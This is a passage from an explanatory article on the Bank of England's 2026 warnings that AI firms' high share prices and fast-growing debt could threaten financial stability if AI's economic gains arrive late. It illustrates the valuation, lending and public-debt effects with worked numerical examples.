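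In its July report, the FPC also repeated the exercise with the earnings that analysts expected over the next three years, and the extra yield was again close to its historical lows. That weakens the investor's answer to the October warning, because shares looked expensive even after allowing for several years of expected growth. When the committee left out the 30 shares most closely tied to AI, the extra yield on the rest was around its lowest since 2007, so high prices were not confined to AI firms. Some of the high prices elsewhere may reflect hopes that ordinary companies will gain from using AI, but the measure can't separate those hopes from other optimism.

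The July report also listed the assumptions behind the profit forecasts, which the FPC had questioned before: that firms could build the data centres and get the chips and electricity for them, that investors would keep providing the money, and that businesses would adopt AI quickly. On adoption, it warned that "technical capability may emerge before revenues are realised". A model can be able to do a job long before employers trust it to, and the developer earns nothing from them while they decide.

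On 31 August Bailey again described AI pricing as "stretched" and listed it among the risks to markets, along with heavy government borrowing and problems in private credit, according to Alencar's *Andrew Bailey warns markets are not ready for the rise (or fall)* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November described actual falls in prices and "repeated swings in investors' expectations" about AI companies' future earnings. It linked the volatility to uncertainty about the pace of data-centre building and how much of the investment would turn into earnings. Despite these falls, the Bank still considered valuations too high on some measures and largely dependent on technology firms making the AI profits that markets expect, according to *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞.

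Investors who sold shares after the first of these warnings would have missed further gains. The S&P 500 rose by around 10% between the December and July reports, and an index of American-listed chip companies rose by 97% in the first half of 2026. High valuations can last for years and give little indication of when prices will fall. The excess CAPE yield is also an imperfect measure of enthusiasm, because it falls when bond yields rise. Government bond yields were close to two-decade highs in several countries by November, so the measure could have fallen that autumn without investors becoming more hopeful about AI.

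### The market in November 2026

AI-related companies make up about half of the S&P 500 by value, up from about a quarter in 2022, according to the Bank of England's July report. The index in turn makes up about half the value of the world's listed shares. Roughly a quarter of the world's stock market wealth is therefore in American companies connected with AI. (The October 2025 figure of 30% covered only the five largest firms, so the two shares are not comparable.)

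The July report predicted that this share would rise further once OpenAI and Anthropic went public. Anthropic did so on 19 November, at $83 a share. The price rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75tn, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

With a discount rate of 10% and growth of 6%, the formula implies that a value of $1.75tn requires a profit of $70bn next year. If the first profit comes three years later than that, it has to be $93bn. A five-year delay raises it to $113bn and a ten-year delay to $182bn, because each extra year of waiting raises the required profit by 10%. These figures are not forecasts for Anthropic. Many investors would use a higher discount rate for a young company, which would make the required profits larger.

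The same price can therefore reflect modest profits soon or enormous profits later. This makes it hard to use share prices alone to test the reported October remark that AI's gains may come later than markets expect. A buyer of Anthropic's shares may already have allowed for a wait of more than five years, which is how long Gartner forecasts a measurable return on AI investment will take. A five-year delay would then do the buyer no harm, but only because the buyer is counting on a much larger profit at the end of it.

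Share prices swung sharply that month. On Thursday 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, the American stock market lost more than £2.4tn in value, according to Alencar, and the main indices regained over 2% the following Monday. In the week of Anthropic's flotation, companies in the Nasdaq composite, an index with many technology firms, lost more than $4tn. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that they had recovered part of it by the 26th.

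Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week, Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above that price, according to another Fortune article, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). If the number of shares did not change, the company's value rose from under $1.5tn to almost $2.2tn in about two weeks. Probably no one learned enough about Anthropic's long-run profits in that time to justify a $700bn difference.

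A small amount of new information can move a price that depends on distant profits. For the imaginary $1tn firm, a 9% fall could mean that investors now expect the profits a year later than before, that they have lowered expected growth from 6% to 5.6%, or that they have raised the discount rate from 10% to 10.4%. A political shock, disappointing results or a rise in bond yields could each cause the same fall, so a bad week for technology shares is weak evidence that investors now share Bailey's view of the timing.

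AI itself may also be raising the discount rate. The Bank of England wrote in November that AI investment increases the demand for capital and may be helping to push up real interest rates around the world. If so, the rush to build data centres reduces the present value of the profits they are supposed to earn, with the largest effect on the most distant profits.

### Who gets the benefit?

The illustrations so far assume that an AI firm's profits rise with its usefulness. The FPC treats this link as a separate uncertainty. In July it questioned both the scale and timing of productivity gains and "the ability of companies to monetise these".

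Suppose a hospital pays £6 to have a clinic letter typed, and an AI model can produce the same letter for 20p in computing costs. If only one company has such a model, it can charge almost £6 and keep nearly all of the £5.80 saving. If a second company has an equally good model, competition will push the price close to 20p, and the hospital will keep the saving. National productivity rises by the same amount in both cases, because the letter takes the same amount of work. But the AI company's shareholders do very well in the first case and very badly in the second, because a price of 20p covers the cost of running the model but contributes nothing to the cost of developing it.

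Open-weight models make the second case more likely. Any company with suitable hardware can download one and sell access to it without having to recover the cost of training. The FPC noted that these models are catching up with closed ones, and Morningstar quotes the Bank as writing in November that they "could run more cheaply than proprietary models". The Bank was writing about security, since users can strip the safeguards from a model they run themselves. But the lower cost attracts hospitals and insurers as well as criminals, and every customer who switches reduces what the closed developers can charge.

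Slow adoption would make this problem worse for the closed developers. A company that is the only one able to automate a task can charge a high price until a cheaper rival learns to do the same. Many customers will pay that price if they reorganise quickly, but if they take three years, the rival may catch up before most of them buy anything. The developer would then permanently lose some of the profits that were only delayed in the second illustration. This could happen even if the economy eventually gets the full benefit of AI.

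A good argument on the other side is that small differences in quality can be worth a lot of money. In the earlier example of a firm that tries an AI agent before paying a freelancer £100, an agent that succeeds on 41.3% of projects brings the average cost to £70.70. An agent that succeeds on 20.8%, as GPT-6 Astra did on the Remote Labor Index, brings it to £91.20. The firm would therefore pay up to £20.50 more per project for the better agent, about ten times the £2 it costs to run. If an open-weight agent reached 40%, however, the better agent would be worth only £1.30 more per project.

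A developer can keep its profits as long as it stays well ahead of models that are free to download, which requires it to keep spending on research. Investors who pay $1.75tn for such a company are relying on its lead as well as on the technology. Chip makers are in a different position because open-weight models also need chips. A price war among developers could even increase demand for chips, unless buyers use models that need less powerful chips.

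### The investors' reply

AI companies make money, which gives their shareholders a strong reply to the comparison with 2000. American share prices rose from March 2026 largely because firms such as the chip designer Nvidia reported high earnings, according to City AM. In its July report, the FPC also gave good earnings news as a reason for the rise.

Bailey accepts this. When Baroness Wheatcroft asked him in June whether he was predicting another dotcom crash, he told her "it is not quite that", because the dotcom bubble had included companies with "no earnings and no prospect of earnings". He called himself "quite a believer in the AI story as an economics proposition". He answered the investors with two objections that apply even if the firms' earnings are real. The first, which he described as a more modest point, was that many of the internet's big pioneers are not the companies that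 matter today, and that pricing every current firm as a long-run winner is "not really consistent with history". The second, which he had made before, was that markets might be too optimistic about speed.

Real earnings affect how far a price can fall. If investors stopped expecting any growth from the imaginary $1tn firm, it would still earn $40bn a year, which is worth $400bn at a discount rate of 10%. Its shareholders would lose 60% of their money, while the owners of a dotcom company with no earnings could lose everything. The other $600bn of the firm's original $1tn value depends on growth that hasn't happened yet.

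Fast growth makes a price more sensitive to timing. The simple formula doesn't work while profits are growing faster than the discount rate, so analysts value the fast years one by one and apply the formula once growth settles down. The table shows this method for another imaginary firm, which makes $10bn next year, using a discount rate of 10% and eventual growth of 6%.

| What happens to profits | Profit in year 10 | Value today | Change in value |
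|---|---|---|---|
| As investors expect: 50% growth for five years | $96bn | $1.27tn | – |
| Later: 25% growth for nine years | $75bn | $0.93tn | −27% |
| Smaller: 50% growth for three years | $48bn | $0.67tn | −47% |

In the "later" case, profits reach about $75bn in year 10 instead of year 6. They still grow by 25% a year, a high rate for almost any company, but the shares are worth 27% less. In the "smaller" case, the firm's results match expectations exactly for the first four years, so investors could not have told from those excellent earnings that the price was too high.

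Part of today's earnings also comes from other AI companies' spending. When a hyperscaler buys chips, the seller counts the sale at once, but the buyer spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them. Suppose a hyperscaler buys $100bn of chips, the seller makes a $60bn profit on them, and the buyer spreads the cost over five years. In the first year, the seller's profit rises by $60bn and the buyer's falls by $20bn. Together they report $40bn more profit than before, even if no customer has yet paid to use the chips. If the hyperscaler then stops buying, the seller no longer earns the $60bn, but the buyer must still deduct $20bn a year for four more years.

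This is ordinary accounting, and it evens out if customers eventually pay enough. But it makes the industry's earnings look best when spending is rising fastest. The Bank of England noted in July that the hyperscalers' spending supplies the revenue of chip, hardware and data-centre firms, and that AI companies' revenue forecasts may partly reflect circular financing. The hyperscalers' free cash flow, the money left over after investment, was already falling, and analysts expected it to fall further.

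Nvidia's profits are good evidence that technology companies want AI chips now, but much weaker evidence about when insurers, hospitals and other users will pay enough for AI to cover the cost of those chips.

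## What could happen to the financial system if the gains come late?

Shareholders who bought into AI too early can wait for their money, because a company doesn't owe them a profit by any particular date. If it starts earning in 2034 instead of 2031, they have made a poor investment but still own their part of the business. But the company must pay interest to lenders and rent to landlords on fixed dates several times a year. If it misses a payment, it is in default, even if its product will eventually be very profitable.

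Suppose, with invented figures, that a company is building data centres that will be worth $12bn if customers arrive on schedule. At a discount rate of 10%, a three-year delay cuts that value by a quarter, to about $9bn. If the company borrowed $8bn, the shareholders' stake falls by 75%, from $4bn to $1bn. The company must also pay interest, which at 7% comes to about $1.7bn over the three years without customers. The data centres are still worth more than the debt, so a patient lender would have good reason to cover the interest. But the company has to ask for the money just after everyone has learned that its revenue will be late.

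A delay in demand costs more when the equipment ages. Chips that cost $10bn and were expected to earn $3bn a year for five years would earn only $6bn if customers arrived three years late, because the chips would have only two useful years left. In July the Bank of England found mixed evidence on how long AI chips last. Shortages keep older chips in demand, but rapid innovation could shorten their useful lives.

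A Bank research note of October 2025 argued that a fall in AI share prices need not have severe consequences for financial stability, but that the consequences would probably grow if companies switched from using their own money to borrowing, according to MLex's *More debt financing for AI infrastructure could test financial stability, BOE warns* (2025). That switch was already under way in 2025, as AI companies' investment needs outgrew the cash their businesses produced.

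The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records a hearing on 14 July at which MPs questioned Bailey and three colleagues. Bobby Dean asked whether the rapid growth of borrowing meant an AI bubble was much closer to bursting than a year before. Stephen Blyth, an external member of the FPC, would not estimate the chance of a burst but thought one would now do more damage.

### How much have AI companies borrowed?

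The FPC's September record put worldwide AI-related debt issuance at about $450bn by early September 2026, which Dina describes as more than double the total for 2025. Oral (2026), in *İngiltere Merkez Bankası’ndan AI ve borç uyarısı*, a report for the Turkish newspaper Dünya, says less precisely that the debt financing AI had reached $450bn after doubling in a year. Readers could take this to mean everything AI companies owe, including loans from earlier years.

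Dina's version fits the Bank's other figures better, since the hyperscalers' bond sales in the first half of 2026 had already passed their total for 2025. It also understates the acceleration, because it compares about eight months of 2026 with all twelve months of 2025. In that version, AI companies borrowed less than $19bn a month in 2025 and about $56bn a month in 2026, roughly three times as much.

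In its November report, the Bank expected the hyperscalers alone to issue more than $305bn of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, Morningstar reports. That is about 8% of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies, those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. The Bank also put the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4tn.

| Amount | Whose | What it counts |
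|---|---|---|
| About $450bn | AI-related companies worldwide | Debt issued in 2026 up to early September |
| Over $305bn | Hyperscalers | Bonds expected for the whole of 2026 |
| Over $4tn | Hyperscalers | Existing debt, plus leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities |

The amounts overlap, so adding them together would double-count. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) makes clear that the $4tn is not an estimate of losses. A company that has promised to buy $50bn of chips will get the chips, and a guarantee may never cost anything. But a hyperscaler has to honour most of these promises whether or not its AI revenue arrives on time, which makes them more like debt than ordinary spending plans. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists six hyperscalers, the five from the July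 report plus SpaceX, so the November totals are not directly comparable with July's.

Until recently, AI companies owed too little for their troubles to matter much to lenders. The five hyperscalers accounted for 3% of outstanding investment-grade debt in US dollars at the end of 2025, but over 15% of new corporate debt issued between January and early May 2026. The change is sharper among riskier borrowers. AI companies made up 1% of a leading index of high-yield bonds (bonds from companies with low credit ratings) at the end of 2025, but 41% of new American high-yield issuance in the first half of 2026, excluding bonds that replaced old ones. The July report also cites an OECD estimate that private credit's share of AI financing rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

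The hyperscalers are strong borrowers. Most are rated AA- or better and have little debt relative to their size, and in July lenders charged them hardly any extra interest despite the large number of new bonds. Smaller companies further down the chain have weaker finances. By November, lower-rated borrowers linked to AI were paying wider credit spreads (the extra interest a company pays over a government), according to EconoTimes, so investors had begun to worry about some AI debt while they kept buying the hyperscalers' bonds.

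### One data centre and its lenders

A hyperscaler can finance a data centre without borrowing the money itself, typically through a special-purpose company that exists only to own that project.

The special-purpose company builds a data centre for $10bn. Its owners put in $1bn and it borrows the other $9bn at 6% over 20 years, which costs it $785m a year. A hyperscaler signs a five-year lease at $900m a year, with the option to renew. Few lenders would accept five years of rent as security for a 20-year loan, so the hyperscaler also guarantees that if it leaves after five years and the building sells for less than $6bn, it will pay the difference. Pension funds and insurers lend $7bn. A private credit fund lends the remaining $2bn, half of it with money from a bank.

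The arrangement appeals to the hyperscaler because it gets its data centre without adding $9bn to the debt in its main accounts, and to the lenders because they earn more than they would on the hyperscaler's own bonds.

Now suppose customers adopt AI more slowly than expected. After five years the hyperscaler has more computing capacity than it can sell, so it leaves. The special-purpose company still owes $7.6bn, but the building sells for only $4bn because it can't support the latest chips. The hyperscaler pays $2bn under its guarantee, so the lenders get back $6bn and lose $1.6bn. The owners lose everything. The private credit fund's share of the loss is about $360m. The fund's own $1bn absorbs this, so the bank loses nothing, but it will probably lend less to such funds afterwards.

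Before the hyperscaler leaves, an outsider would struggle to work out how much it owes. The debt in its main accounts understates the total, but adding the full $9bn overstates it because the guarantee is limited. The correct figure depends on the wording of the lease and the guarantee. With hundreds of projects on different terms, the Bank's complaint that such arrangements make future liabilities harder to assess seems reasonable.

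The loan in the example lasts four times as long as the lease. Most AI debt so far has had a term of more than ten years and has paid for buildings, the part of a data centre that lasts longest. But JP Morgan, which the July report cites, estimates that AI chips may need over $2tn of funding in the next five years. Lenders who prefer long loans would then be financing equipment with a short and uncertain life.

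Circular financing also hides risk. For example, a chip maker might invest $10bn in a model developer, which uses the money as the first payment on a $30bn contract to rent computing power from a data-centre company. The data-centre company borrows $20bn against that contract and spends it on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $20bn of sales, the data-centre company has a customer for years ahead, and the developer has a famous investor. Each looks healthier because of the others, but all three depend on the developer earning enough from its customers to pay the remaining $20bn of rent. If those customers come three years late, all three companies are in trouble at the same time.

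Such deals can be sound. A chip maker may understand a developer's prospects better than a bank does, in which case its willingness to invest is useful information. It is less useful when the whole industry shares the same hopes about when the gains will come.

The lenders may not notice how much they depend on those hopes. An insurer might own a hyperscaler's bonds, shares in a chip maker and part of a fund that lends to data centres, and classify them as corporate debt, technology and property. The July report therefore warned financial firms that their exposure to AI could be greater than they thought. When John Grady asked at the July hearing whether investors understood how private credit connects with other markets, Blyth called it "still an open question". He pointed to the unexpected losses some banks suffered when First Brands and Tricolor went bankrupt.

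### How losses could spread

Bank staff have estimated what a large fall in AI share prices would do to Britain. In their scenario, published in July, investors lower their expectations for AI's productivity and profits, and American shares fall by 45% over six quarters. Credit spreads rise by 3.5 percentage points, the dollar weakens for a long time, and British GDP ends up 2.2 percentage points lower. That fall in GDP is more than four times the 0.5% that British firms say AI has added to their productivity so far.

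Falling share prices account for only about 36% of the damage to British output, or 0.8 percentage points. People feel poorer and spend less, and companies find it harder to raise money by selling new shares. More expensive credit accounts for about half, or 1.1 points. A British manufacturer renewing a £10m loan would pay up to £350,000 more a year, even if it had never bought any AI. Bailey told MPs in July that the effect on the markets was now large enough to "wash over" Britain, although few of the companies concerned are British.

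Indebted investors can make such a fall steeper. Suppose a hedge fund has $100m of its own money and borrows $300m to buy $400m of chip makers' shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund loses $40m, leaving it with $360m of shares, of which $60m is its own money. If its lender allows it no more than $4 of shares for every $1 of its own, it has to sell $120m of them, a third of its holding. Those sales lower the price for every other fund in the same position.

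Hedge funds' balances with prime brokers, the bank departments that finance their trades, rose by around 40% in the year to July and reached a record. The funds had also crowded into a few sectors, including chips. Ordinary investors were also using leverage, through exchange-traded funds that borrow or use derivatives to multiply the daily movement of a group of shares. Americans held around $200bn in these leveraged funds. If all of them doubled the market's movements, a 5% fall would force them to sell about $20bn of shares that day. That is small for a market in which ordinary exchange-traded funds hold $15tn, but the sales would come when prices were already falling.

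A fund that needs cash quickly may sell whatever it can, including government bonds. Bailey told the committee that the large funds borrowing to trade gilts tend to do the same with other governments' bonds, so losses in one country can lead to sales in another.

Share prices can fall within minutes, but credit losses take longer to appear because a data-centre company can keep paying interest from its reserves for a year or more. Once it stops paying, its lenders lose money and lend more cautiously to everyone else. Randall Kroszner, another external member of the FPC, told MPs that whatever happens elsewhere in the system, "the risks always go back to the bank balance sheets". Banks that own no AI debt can still be exposed to these losses because banks are the largest lenders to hedge funds and private credit funds.

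In July the Bank judged that a fall in share prices alone would be unlikely to threaten British financial stability directly. Its scenario was harsher than that, though still within the range of two earlier stress tests that British banks had passed. But in the scenario the markets for British and American government bonds kept working well, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious if they had not.

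### Could late AI gains make government borrowing dearer?

Governments owe more than the AI industry does, and according to the July report, markets expect AI to make government debts easier to bear by raising economic growth. If investors became less hopeful about AI, they could demand higher interest from governments, especially those with high debts and growth prospects that depend heavily on AI.

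Economists usually judge a government's debt by comparing it with GDP, because GDP is roughly what the government can tax. The ratio changes like this from one year to the next:

change in debt ratio ≈ debt ratio × (interest rate − growth rate of GDP) + primary deficit

The primary deficit is government spending, excluding interest, minus revenue, as a share of GDP. Both rates include inflation. Slower growth raises the debt ratio because GDP grows less relative to existing debt and the government collects less tax.

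The table shows the effect for an imaginary country whose government owes 100% of GDP, close to Britain's level. The government collects 40% of GDP in tax and at first spends the same amount, excluding interest. It expects growth of 4% a year, including half a percentage point from AI, and sticks to spending plans based on that forecast.

| What happens | Growth | Interest rate | Debt after ten years |
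|---|---|---|---|
| AI's gains arrive on time | 4% | 4% | 100% of GDP |
| No gains within ten years | 3.5% | 4% | 116% of GDP |
| No gains, and investors demand more interest | 3.5% | 4.5% | 121% of GDP |

In the middle row, slower GDP growth adds about five percentage points and the lost tax revenue adds eleven. In practice, the government would probably cut its spending plans or raise taxes before ten years had passed. The last row also exaggerates how quickly higher interest rates would hurt Britain, because it applies them to all the debt at once. The government would pay the higher rate only on what it borrows after rates rise, and British government bonds have longer left to run, on average, than those of most OECD countries. However, governments around the world, including Britain's, have been borrowing for shorter periods, which means they have to renew their loans sooner.

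In July Bailey told MPs that public debt would now be about ten percentage points of GDP lower if Britain had grown one percentage point faster each year over the past 17 years. He was putting a figure on the "naive" calculation he had described to the Lords. The calculation presumably keeps deficits at the same share of GDP, so it mainly captures the smaller of the two effects.

The tax effect can be large even over a short period. In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the British government's official budget forecasts, lowered its medium-term forecast for growth in output per hour by 0.3 percentage points, to 1% a year. It estimated that this would reduce tax receipts by about £16bn in 2029–30. The OBR made the change because productivity had been weak for years, not because of AI. But if a future budget counted on 0.3 points a year from AI and the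 gains came five years late, the budget would fall short by a similar amount.

AI can also raise government borrowing costs while investors are still enthusiastic about it, because companies building data centres compete with governments for the world's savings. How far this has already raised real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) is unknown. As of July, the Bank had found little evidence that AI companies were crowding other borrowers out of the market.

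Government bond prices might even rise if AI shares collapsed. Investors who leave the stock market often buy government bonds, which lowers the interest that governments pay. Companies that stopped building data centres would also no longer compete with governments for savings. Bailey also told MPs to expect some adjustment in British interest rates if an AI bubble burst, although the Bank has less room to cut while inflation is above its target.

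A long delay without a collapse could therefore be more awkward for governments. Real interest rates stay higher as long as companies keep borrowing to build, but the extra growth and tax revenue that were supposed to cover the higher interest costs have not arrived.

The way hedge funds finance their gilt purchases adds to the danger. They buy many gilts with short loans from the repo market, where a borrower sells a bond as security and promises to buy it back soon at a slightly higher price. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that such trades had reached a record of almost £100bn in November 2025, most of them by a small number of mainly American-managed funds. The funds need to renew these loans very often. If lenders refused, the funds might have to sell their gilts all at once, which would drive up the British government's borrowing costs regardless of what anyone thought about AI.

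Lenders can limit the risk with a haircut, the gap between a bond's value and the amount they will lend against it. With a 2% haircut, a fund needs £2m of its own money to hold £100m of gilts, and with no haircut it needs none. Blyth, who used to trade in this market, told MPs that as a trader he would have preferred no haircut and unlimited borrowing, but as a member of the FPC he favoured a minimum haircut.

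So far, gilt yields have risen for other reasons. The Bank of England attributed the increase up to November mainly to higher energy prices and resilient growth, which led investors to expect higher interest rates from the Bank. The mechanism was clearer in France, where worries about politics and public finances pushed up the government's borrowing costs. Hedge funds that were cutting their debts appear to have pushed those costs up further, but this had little effect on gilts.

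### What has the Bank done about it?

The Bank cannot tell American companies how much to borrow, so it has concentrated on finding out whether British banks could survive the consequences and who would bear the losses.

Besides relying on the stress tests, the FPC has kept the countercyclical capital buffer at 2%, but it has been easing other requirements. In December 2025 it lowered its benchmark for bank capital from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. The BBC reported that the change would take effect in 2027 and that the committee wanted to make lending to households and businesses easier. In November 2026 the Bank completed a wider review of capital rules, which could let banks lend £175bn more, according to Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026). The Bank announced this alongside its warning about $4tn of AI commitments.

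MPs had already criticised the policy from both sides in July. John Glen passed on the banks' complaint that capital requirements were still too strict, while Chris Coghlan recalled that banks had made the same argument before 2008. Bailey said that the 2008 crisis influenced his thinking "a lot", and that banks now earned enough to increase both their capital and their lending. He also said that new international rules were lowering the requirements for individual banks, so the FPC had adjusted its benchmark to match. Blyth added that academics and bank analysts had told the Bank that capital should, if anything, be higher.

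The Bank bases its case for looser rules on the strength of banks today, but much of the AI risk is building up among the funds that borrow from them. In July most but not all FPC members supported changes to the leverage ratio, which limits how much banks can lend for each pound of capital, regardless of how risky the loans are. Bailey said the Bank would first check whether the changes might encourage banks to lend more to hedge funds. Kroszner thought the 0.2 percentage point reduction was too small to make a difference.

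Reform of the gilt market has been slow. In September 2025 the Bank published ideas for minimum haircuts and central clearing (in which an institution stands between borrower and lender), and market participants had mixed views on them. When Yuan Yang asked in July when the new rules would come, Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank's executive director for financial stability strategy and risk, said that doing nothing was "not really an option", but promised only an update on the Bank's thinking later in the year.

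The Bank has made more progress in gathering information. It is running an exercise with the main firms in private markets to see how they would react to a shock and to each other's reactions. Benjamin told MPs that all the major firms had agreed to take part, although many are based abroad and the Bank can't compel them. Kroszner called the exercise an important first step but said the Bank still did not have all the data. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. He wants countries to share more information about funds that operate across borders.

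The July report set out a framework for monitoring AI that covers the industry's capacity to build, its access to finance, the abilities of its models, and the decisions of businesses and households to adopt them. Bank staff will also add AI lending to their regular checks on banks and markets. But the FPC has a competing aim, which is to find obstacles to long-term investment that it could help remove. Britain has more data centres planned than any other European country, and the committee expects them to support growth and so make the financial system safer, which may well be right for data centres that find customers on time.

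In July, at the end of the discussion of gilts, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, asked whether the Bank was ready for trouble in that market. Bailey said it had "a lot more tools than we used to", and Benjamin answered "Yes."

November's fall in technology shares partly tested the financial system. Some hedge funds cut their borrowing, which made the price movements larger, but other markets were little affected. The gilt and repo markets kept working well, with a normal gap between buying and selling prices. Hedge funds' net borrowing against gilts had also fallen somewhat since July, though their debts were still high by past standards. British households and companies owe less than they have on average in the past, which would help them through a downturn.

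This is good evidence that the system can cope with a sudden fall in AI shares. But prices partly recovered within days, whereas in the Bank's scenario they fall for a year and a half. A short fall also does little to test borrowers, because few have to renew a loan in any given week. The Bank expects AI companies to need even more finance in 2027, and to raise it from a wider range of lenders and shareholders.
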